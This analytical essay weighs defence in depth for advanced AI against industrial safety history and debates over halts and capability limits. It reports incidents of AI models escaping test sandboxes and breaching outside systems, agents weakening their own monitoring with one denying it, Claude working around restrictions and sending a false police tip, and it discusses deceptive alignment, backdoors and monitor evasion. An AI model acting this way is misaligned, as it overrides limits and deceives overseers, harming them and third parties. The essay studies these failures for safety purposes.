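Successive owners of the Institute plant kept a dangerous chemical behind safeguards for decades before Bayer gave it up. Developers of advanced AI also mostly put safeguards around their hazard, a model with a dangerous ability such as breaking into computers. They have a reason to keep that ability, since programmers use the same skills to find and repair security flaws.

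AI researchers used to speak of finding *the* solution to alignment. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call this the "unitary model" of AI safety and think that defence in depth has become more prominent. No method has proved reliable enough to be used alone. Dung and Mai quote the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a review for governments chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which concluded that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, opens with the heading "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle".

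### From training data to public release

The earliest safeguard is the choice of training data. A language model learns from text, and its developer can leave out material that teaches a dangerous skill.

Alignment training comes next. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. In a newer variant, another AI does much of the judging, using written principles. OpenAI now also trains its models to be more honest about their own actions and to stop exploiting flaws in how training scores them, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

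Developers then test what the model can do and how it behaves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating determines how strict the later safeguards have to be, so if the company rates a model too low, all of them will be weaker.

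Monitoring means watching what the model does while it works. Since August 2026, OpenAI has run small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, a word or piece of a word. The detectors pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down. In the most serious cases the system pages staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

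Containment limits what a model can reach. OpenAI trains its research models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, without live internet access. It tests the barriers by having teams of models try to escape. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* describes a system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The design is fail-safe, so the output of the most capable research models also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable.

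A model and its safeguards have to pass one safety review before employees can use the model with the internet and company systems, and another before the model is released to the public. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its standards.

Outside assessors check some of this work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The four publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave six METR staff similar access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

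The last safeguard is the law on reporting accidents. Other companies can learn from a report, though it comes too late to prevent the accident it describes. California has required incident reports within 15 days since January 2026. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices match California's law and the European Union's code of practice for AI. In November, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which, the state alleges, its AI agents escaped from testing environments. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser.

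OpenAI also wants to explain in writing why each major training run is safe enough to continue. Aviation and nuclear power companies call such a document a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes this as an aspiration. It acknowledges that the argument will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

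### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Leonard Dung (Ruhr University Bochum) and Florian Mai (University of Bonn) asked whether alignment techniques fail under the same conditions. They chose seven techniques and seven "failure modes", conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety.

One failure mode is deceptive alignment. A model might behave well in training because good behaviour keeps its developers from changing it, and then behave differently once people rely on it. Human and AI judges who see only the good behaviour will both reward it.

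Another problem arises when judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it. A finished sudoku is easy to check, but checking the design of a new drug may take as much expertise as inventing it. Training then rewards answers that look right to the judge, whether or not they are right.

Emergent misalignment is a more recent discovery. Dung and Mai cite experiments in which Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained language models on one narrow task, writing insecure code, and the models then behaved badly in many unrelated areas. A company could cause the same thing by accident.

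The remaining four are sudden or extreme growth in a model's abilities, collusion between AI systems, dangerous generalization from training to new situations, and an unwillingness to accept the burden that researchers call a technique's safety tax. The counts below come from Dung and Mai's summary table.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People judge the model's answers | 5 |
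| AI feedback | Another AI judges the answers | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the results | 2 |
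| Scientist AI | The AI explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already build models. They also share almost all their failure modes. All five that can affect RLHF can also affect the other two. The only other one is collusion, which cannot affect RLHF because people give the feedback. A company that used all three would therefore have much less protection than three independent safeguards would give, for the same reason that a fourth safeguard added so little in the calculation of shared failure.

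Some experimental evidence supports this. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), whom Dung and Mai also cite, studied a model with a "backdoor", a hidden trigger that made it misbehave. Training with human feedback, good examples or deliberately difficult cases could fail to remove it, even in combination.

Dung and Mai recommend prioritizing techniques that fail for different reasons, even when each is less reliable alone. They suggest combining debate with representation engineering, which have largely different weaknesses and cost only moderately more than current methods. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice on the most capable models. They think publicly funded projects should develop Scientist AI and perhaps iterated amplification, because private companies are unlikely to accept the cost while their rivals do not. They also want more research on how models generalize from alignment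 training, a weakness of every technique in the table except Scientist AI.

These judgements are theoretical, and Dung and Mai call them "highly exploratory and uncertain". Their table and text are also inconsistent in places. In the table, iterated amplification is not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both, which would raise its count of failure modes from two to four. For Scientist AI, they mark growth in abilities as unclear in the table but call it a failure mode in the text. In the discussion, they treat representation engineering as free of dangerous generalization, although they list this as one of its weaknesses in both the table and the detailed analysis. The suggested combination with debate is therefore somewhat less attractive, because debate has the same weakness.

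None of these discrepancies affects the finding about the three cheap techniques. But techniques that share a failure mode don't always fail together. Human and AI judges may both struggle to assess a difficult answer but make different mistakes, in which case using both would help. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring, testing and containment, so the incidents of 2026 are better evidence of whether those fail along with alignment training.

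### When the test switched off the safeguards

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models broke out of their isolation and compromised parts of OpenAI's research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities.

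Monitoring might have caught the escape early, but OpenAI was not running it on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). This underestimate probably also made the isolation seem strong enough. People at Bhopal made a similar mistake when they believed that the danger had ended with production.

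In a second breach, in September, a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, but this time monitors detected it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap. Containment failed but monitoring worked, which is how defence in depth should operate. This is a single, self-reported case, but it suggests that the monitoring added over the summer was worthwhile.

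Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. These incidents also had causes in common, so they are closer to one repeated failure than to four independent ones. The same outside partner had built all the tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. Claude also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released models, which is normal for such tests.

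Anthropic's first search for these incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the model also had internet access. The company came across that set in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR for an outside review, and found an incident from January in it.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is fairly reassuring, though finding four known cases is a small test of such a large search. Nobody could read that many transcripts by hand, but a Claude model may miss the same problems in another Claude model's work that the developers missed during training.

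### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Safeguards can also fail together when the failure of one disables another. On 20 October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then denied having done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that both cases happened during internal coding tasks and that the company did not rank them among its most severe.

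Even if the cause was harmless, these cases undermine the common argument for layered safety that monitoring will catch a model whose alignment training has failed. If a badly aligned model can alter the monitoring, the chance that both fail is close to the chance that alignment training fails.

OpenAI has described a related problem with a model that worked on long tasks. Each step could look acceptable on its own, even though the whole sequence led to a result nobody would have approved. The company stopped employees from using the model and rebuilt its safety system to judge sequences of actions as well as single ones.

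Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers less serious behaviour on real websites and systems. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data and got round the limits of a web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, but it briefed the White House and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could check its security and monitoring.

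Most of these cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence. When Claude could not finish a task within its rules, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The tasks were ordinary, such as web searches, data collection and filling in forms. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures, according to a summary by the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR. But people give AI systems vague instructions every day, so the company also relies on alignment training and automated detectors.

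The Swiss cheese model of layered safety assumes that the holes in the layers line up by chance. Unlike the methyl isocyanate that leaked at Bhopal, an AI agent can keep trying other routes when one is blocked. An agent that does this will find a hole more often than chance would suggest, even if it has no harmful aim.

In one of the cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A legal deadline for reporting would do little to shorten such a delay if the company was unaware of the incident for most of that time.

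### Reading a model's reasoning

Many monitors depend on a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out while working through a problem. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, warned on 3 December 2026 that this written reasoning may become less useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

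Several monitors that read the same chain of thought are vulnerable to a common-cause failure, because they will all miss a plan that the model never writes down. The obvious remedy is to inspect the model's internal activity directly, and Anthropic already uses some monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text. But Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

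The team had long aimed to understand models completely by breaking them down into interpretable parts. That has proved difficult, and the team now focuses on work that should improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. Complete understanding might have come close to a single fix for deception, because developers could have checked a model's aims directly. These two leading teams now treat interpretability as one useful tool among several.

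### Removing a dangerous ability at its source

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried something closer to inherently safer design. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model still scored well above Moonshot's previous one, which scored 33 per cent.

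Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next. The removal cut that rise by 9.5 points, about a sixth. One likely reason is that attacking software takes much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing it, so a model can learn most of the skill from harmless material. White phosphorus was different because chemists could make a match that lit just as easily without it.

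The removal probably also took some of the model's help away from security staff who use it to look for flaws in their own systems. Otherwise, it seems to have done Moonshot little harm. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led an independent index of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Removing data is especially useful for a model of this kind, because Moonshot could no longer monitor, contain or withdraw every copy once it had published the weights (the numbers that make up the model) on 4 November. Anything the model never learned is missing from every copy, but users can train their copies further, so the protection may not last.

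Bengio and his colleagues have proposed the more drastic step of removing the AI's own goals. Their system, which they call a Scientist AI, would explain the world and answer questions. One part would form theories about what it observes, and another would use them to answer questions and state how uncertain each answer is. Developers would train both parts from scratch to weigh competing theories by how well they fit the evidence, instead of rewarding the system for completing tasks.

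If the design works, it removes the source of several failure modes at once. A system with no goals has no reason to deceive its developers or resist being shut down. It could help scientists with research, or check an ordinary AI agent's plans and block the dangerous ones.

Dung and Mai think that, for the foreseeable future, a Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than models trained in the usual way, so companies would have a strong incentive to use the usual models. Because it only answers questions, it also could not replace the agents many customers now pay for, such as those that book travel or repair software. People could still misuse its answers, and a sufficiently capable system might develop goals that nobody trained it to have.

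### What would make the safeguards more independent

Some shared causes of failure are easy to fix. A company that tests a model's hacking ability has to turn off the safeguards that make the model refuse, but it can make isolation and monitoring stricter than usual during the test. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools, and it applies its strictest security to work with Astra and other models built for cybersecurity.

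Developers can also keep safeguards out of the agents' reach. An agent that is fixing code doesn't need permission to change the system that monitors it. OpenAI says it has designed its new network controls so that breaking into one service does not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. Control Room's fail-safe design helps in a similar way, because disabling Control Room stops the most capable research models.

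Monitors are more independent when they use different evidence. A model that stops writing down its reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads text, but the network still records which computers the model contacts. Developers should also keep at least one detector out of training, because it will then be a better check on whether the training worked. Dung and Mai warn that training based on a model's internal patterns may teach it to deceive more effectively.

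OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This is probably unavoidable given how fast agents work. But if the defending model came from the same training as the one it monitors, the two may share weaknesses and could collude. Using another company's model for some of the monitoring would reduce these risks, as would having people check a random sample of the results.

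Outside assessors have different incentives from a company's staff, although the company still controls their access. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a mistake in its methods could affect two of the leading developers at once. This is a reason for developers to use several assessors, as OpenAI does.

Companies could also measure how often their safeguards fail together. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful actions overall but 50% of those taken by models that have escaped from a sandbox. A safety case that used the 10% figure to estimate the risk of an unnoticed escape would understate that risk fivefold. Developers can estimate the higher figure by staging escapes and counting how many the monitors catch. OpenAI already has its models attack the barriers, so it could collect much of this information from those tests.

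The company itself is the hardest shared cause to remove. The same managers decide how much to spend on monitoring, how long to test and when to release, all under pressure from competitors. OpenAI says its new security measures have brought "great cost and delays" to its research. A company that was losing money or falling behind could cut several safeguards in the same month, as the managers at Bhopal did. Legal requirements and assessors who are free to publish offer some protection, because a company cannot cancel them to save money.

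## Do the lessons carry over to advanced AI?

Engineers were drawing lessons for computing from older machines long before today's AI. In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992), Nancy Leveson, then a computer scientist at the University of Washington, compared software with the boilers that killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century. She worried that software was taking control of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical machines faster than anyone was learning to make it safe.

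### Exploding boilers and unreliable software

James Watt's steam engines ran at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Watt opposed higher pressures because he expected boilers to explode. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, and many boilers exploded, especially on steamboats. IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), which reprints Leveson's paper, gives an official American estimate that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people from 1816 to 1848.

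Engineers fitted boilers with a valve that released steam at high pressure and a lead plug that melted if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. Nobody yet understood what went on inside a boiler, and operators could get more work out of an engine by overriding the safety devices. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia then spent six years on experiments, partly funded by the first federal grant for technological research. In 1852 Congress passed a law that reduced steamboat accidents but did not cover boilers on land. Britain enforced higher standards on all boilers. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, about 14 times as many per person.

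Leveson thought software engineers were also inventing faster than they were learning why their inventions worked. This describes advanced AI well, since developers can train a model to find unknown security flaws but cannot fully explain how it finds them.

She was also right about shared failures. Aircraft makers had separate teams write several versions of the same program and used the majority answer. Experiments cast doubt on the assumption that the versions would fail independently, and the same doubt applies to AI models that monitor one another after similar training. She also cited the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose makers had replaced its hardware safety locks with software. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, and the company eventually put hardware locks back.

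Her advice to keep critical software simple is harder to apply to AI. She praised a Canadian nuclear shutdown program of about 6,000 lines, short enough for engineers to verify. A language model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can check in that way. Developers can still follow her advice for the equipment around the model, such as the switch that stops it.

Leveson noted that computers, unlike boilers, were starting to control systems so destructive that "even a few accidents may be disastrous". The United States took decades to make steamboats safer, and thousands of people died in that time. The dispute over AI is largely about whether people will have the same chance to learn from accidents.

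### Crawford's case against all-or-nothing thinking

Jason Crawford expects AI to become safe gradually, through many layers of defence. In his Roots of Progress essay, he criticizes AI safety researchers who dismiss any proposal that would not withstand the most powerful AI imaginable. He calls this "all-or-nothing thinking" and wants people to adopt every idea that adds some security.

Crawford grants that these researchers have good reasons. Half-measures can create a false sense of security, weaknesses often stay hidden until a disaster exposes them, and some disasters may be too large to learn from.

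The simple calculation below uses invented yearly risks to show how much partial measures can help against a disaster that people could not recover from.

| Chance of the disaster each year | Chance of avoiding it for 30 years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 97% |

Each reduction in risk is worth having even though none makes the technology completely safe, which supports Crawford. But a constant risk, however small, will eventually lead to the disaster, so the risk has to keep falling. If it starts at 1% a year and halves every five years, the chance that the disaster never happens is about 90%, however long people use the technology.

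Crawford's case therefore depends on people continuing to reduce the risk without the disaster itself to learn from. In an earlier essay, *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* (The Roots of Progress), he admits that in the past "people had to die before safety measures were put in place". He adds that societies have since learned to test drugs and consumer products before selling them, and he wants AI developers to do the same.

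### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more fully that AI will follow the usual pattern. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough. They do not mean that it will be unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

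Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products and getting people to use them. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which would give regulators time to respond.

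One of their examples, though, shows that slow adoption does not guarantee that people find a technology's faults before it is in use. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Doctors were already using it when this became known.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI's risks come mainly from its use, not its development. The breach of July 2026 is a counterexample, since OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects more generally that AI may affect society gradually at first, but this does not mean it will continue to behave like earlier technologies.

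Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy is resilience, preparing society to withstand and recover from harm wherever it starts. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show a model whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so they would rely more on email filters, secure browsers and staff training than on the model's refusal. Cities did something similar when they built in brick, which made it harder for a fire to spread but did little to prevent sparks.

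The follow-up essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026) argues that restricting access to advanced AI may help briefly but "is not a silver bullet", because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best. It notes that software has long been better than unaided people at finding security flaws, and that defenders benefited from having it too. But it acknowledges that early computer worms did serious damage before defences improved, and that governments have invested too little in resilience.

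### What Waymo has learned from its failures

In one of their best examples, Narayanan and Kapoor compare four self-driving car companies and find that the more careful ones did better. Waymo, Google's sister company, was the safest and led the market. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny.

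Waymo has since built up a much longer record, with more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis, which Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The record is much weaker evidence about deaths, because American drivers have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, which would mean only about three over this distance.

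On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, the company had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

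This is how learning from limited failures should work. The cars made mistakes that apparently hurt nobody, the regulator stopped the risky part of the service, and the rest continued. Because the cars share software, a flaw affects the whole fleet, but the company can also send a repair to every car.

These lessons apply less well to AI agents with access to computer networks. An agent can reach distant systems within seconds, whereas a driverless car can hit only what is near it. The car also stops when the company suspends the service, but some agents have already worked around restrictions or weakened the software that monitored them.

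### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect the pattern to break

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue the opposite in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They believe that if anyone uses anything like current methods to build a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans at almost every mental task, it will kill everyone. The part of their argument that bears on the history of safety runs as follows:

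1. People made past technologies safe by learning from accidents that left survivors.
2. A superintelligence that escaped human control might leave no survivors, so its safeguards would have to work the first time.
3. Fire and gas have no aims, but a superintelligence might have aims that conflict with ours and act against the safeguards.
4. Nobody knows how to give an AI the right aims reliably, so nobody should build one.

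**Learning from accidents.** Some safety improvements have come from testing rather than from accidents. Chemists, for example, spent years testing the replacements for CFCs before selling them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI researchers lack the understanding that makes such tests reliable, and they compare the field to alchemy. The history of refrigerants gives their argument some support, because Thomas Midgley tested whether CFC-12 was safe to breathe but not how it affected ozone.

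**No second try.** Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will not give an AI important responsibilities until it has proved reliable with lesser ones, so an AI that took its instructions too literally would fail early, while the damage was still small. The incidents of 2026 partly support this argument, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the July escape and caught the September escape.

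Yudkowsky and Soares answer that success with weaker systems proves little. An AI may behave well because it cannot defeat its developers, and its behaviour could change once it can. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but cannot repair by hand in space. France's coal mines also had a steadily improving safety record before the Courrières disaster.

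The July breach also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people will hand over power in careful stages, because the models gained access that nobody had given them.

Unlike industrial and chemical hazards, an advanced AI can have aims. Developers adjust an AI's internal numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing aims into its code, so nobody can be sure what aims result. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it provided energy. People then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. An AI might similarly want something its developers never intended. With almost any aim, it would benefit from having more resources and from preventing people from switching it off, even if it had no ill will towards them.

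Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has objected that this reasoning tacitly assumes that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. One reply in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong discussion of his views, is that this is "a carefully argued conclusion", not an assumption. The behavior of AI agents in 2026 does not clearly support either side. They got round restrictions to finish ordinary tasks, which suggests persistence, but there is no good evidence that they sought power.

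Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, before further measurements settled the question. But the comparison illustrates the kind of uncertainty, not its size, and astronomers had to take those measurements to resolve it. Narayanan and Kapoor see deception by AI as an engineering problem. They say developers have an advantage because they can examine a model's internal workings, but the tools for doing so are not yet reliable enough to be a main defence.

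Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI safety to computer security, where attackers search for the rare case that a system handles badly. If a lock wrongly opens for one key in a million, someone who tries a key at random will almost never open it, but someone who can work out which key it is will open it every time. People have long dealt with deliberate attackers, such as arsonists and burglars, but those attackers were no more capable than all their opponents combined.

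The argument is strongest as a reason not to treat a record of small accidents as proof of safety, but it does not establish that everyone would die. That outcome would require an AI to acquire dangerous aims, hide them well enough and overcome every defence, and there is no direct evidence about a system that could do all three.

### Would a halt on AI meet the conditions for a ban?

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to developing more capable AI. Governments would monitor the specialized chips used to train it, and nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without supervision. Governments would also ban publishing research that makes AI more powerful or efficient.

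The bans on white phosphorus matches and leaded petrol worked under five conditions, and a halt on AI would meet them only in part.

| Condition | A halt on more capable AI |
|---|---|
| One identifiable source of the harm | Mostly, if the danger comes from very large training runs |
| Few producers | Yes at the frontier, but many more a few months behind |
| A workable substitute | For some uses, existing or specialized AI |
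| A benefit separable from the harm | Often not |
| Detectable violations | Yes for large data centres, less so for small ones |

Separating the benefit from the harm is probably the hardest condition to meet, because the ability to find flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders.

The two sides also disagree about enforcement. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, which is so hard to obtain that limits on nuclear weapons have been at least partly enforceable. Yudkowsky and Soares think advanced chips can serve the same purpose, since only a few factories make them. They are probably right that controlling chips would slow the largest projects. But better methods keep reducing the number of chips a given ability requires, so their plan also restricts research. That supports Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that such controls would become more intrusive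 over time.

A halt to advanced AI development would be more like the CFC phase-out than the match ban, because it would need trade restrictions and independent measurements as well as a treaty. It would also have to come before anyone could prove the danger, and in 1926 leaded petrol stayed on sale because nobody had proved it was dangerous.

An unnecessary halt would still harm people, for example by delaying cures. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But governments could lift an unnecessary halt, while the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would be irreversible. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the disaster is.

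### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he says that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI and that it is possible to build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can help improve itself, and measures to pace AI development in general. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The government could also block training or releases.

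A company that takes six months to build each generation of models would build six generations in three years. With a 90-day wait before starting each new one, it would build four. The real effect would be smaller, because developers could start work on the next model with the previous one's help. The delay would be useful only if people spent it on testing and repairs.

David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. In September he had told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he thought at the time that developers could slow down by themselves and that product liability, not an approval system, should keep them in check.

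The worry about capture is reasonable, since large companies can afford audits that might ruin a small competitor. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But lawmakers can design rules to limit capture. The American tax on white phosphorus matches, for example, created no monopoly, because Diamond had shared its patent on safer matches. An AI law could also protect competition by exempting small developers.

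Sacks's preference for voluntary action has less support in the history of safety. A fireworks maker who thought white phosphorus too dangerous kept using it because his competitors did. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, and stricter European liability rules are due to start on 9 December 2026. But a disaster could cause more damage than a company can pay for, and a large enough one might leave no court in which to sue.

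Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first essay in September, but Terry (2026) reports a "chilly reception" to his proposals outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

### Limits on how capable AI may become

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a way to keep building smarter AI without giving up human control.

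The proposal resembles Bayer's decision to store less methyl isocyanate at its plant in Institute, West Virginia, which limited the damage a failure could do. But companies might respond by running many more copies of a permitted model, much as a plant with a smaller chemical tank needs more deliveries.

A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested using perplexity to measure the limits, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the *n* words or pieces of words that appear in the text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that gives each correct word a probability of one quarter scores 4, and a perfect predictor scores 1. Lower scores mean better prediction, so a limit on ability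 would be a minimum perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous system.

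Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. Downes (2026) argues in *People must remain in control of the future* that the plan amounts to having no limits at all. That is a little harsh, because having to demonstrate safeguards could restrain companies if an outsider judged the evidence. Otherwise, the plan would be another voluntary programme like the chemical industry's Responsible Care.

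### The facts in dispute

**Do warnings come early?** Crawford, Narayanan and Kapoor expect smaller failures to reveal most problems before a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that governments would respond in time. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page on the website for their book, If Anyone Builds It, said that as of August 2025 governments had not produced "anything approaching a serious response". That is less true now. Amodei reports that the White House has since taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China and has called for outside evaluators inside AI companies. The breaches of 2026 were early warnings that led to pauses and stricter monitoring. But if models get better at hiding what they do, warnings could become rarer without AI becoming safer.

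AI failures have stayed limited so far, even when agents escaped from tests. The best evidence on whether they stay limited would compare the damage from each year's worst incident with how capable the models were. If damage stayed small as models became much more capable, Narayanan and Kapoor's view would look stronger. If damage grew with capability, that would favour much tighter limits. Neither result would rule out a rare disaster of a new kind.

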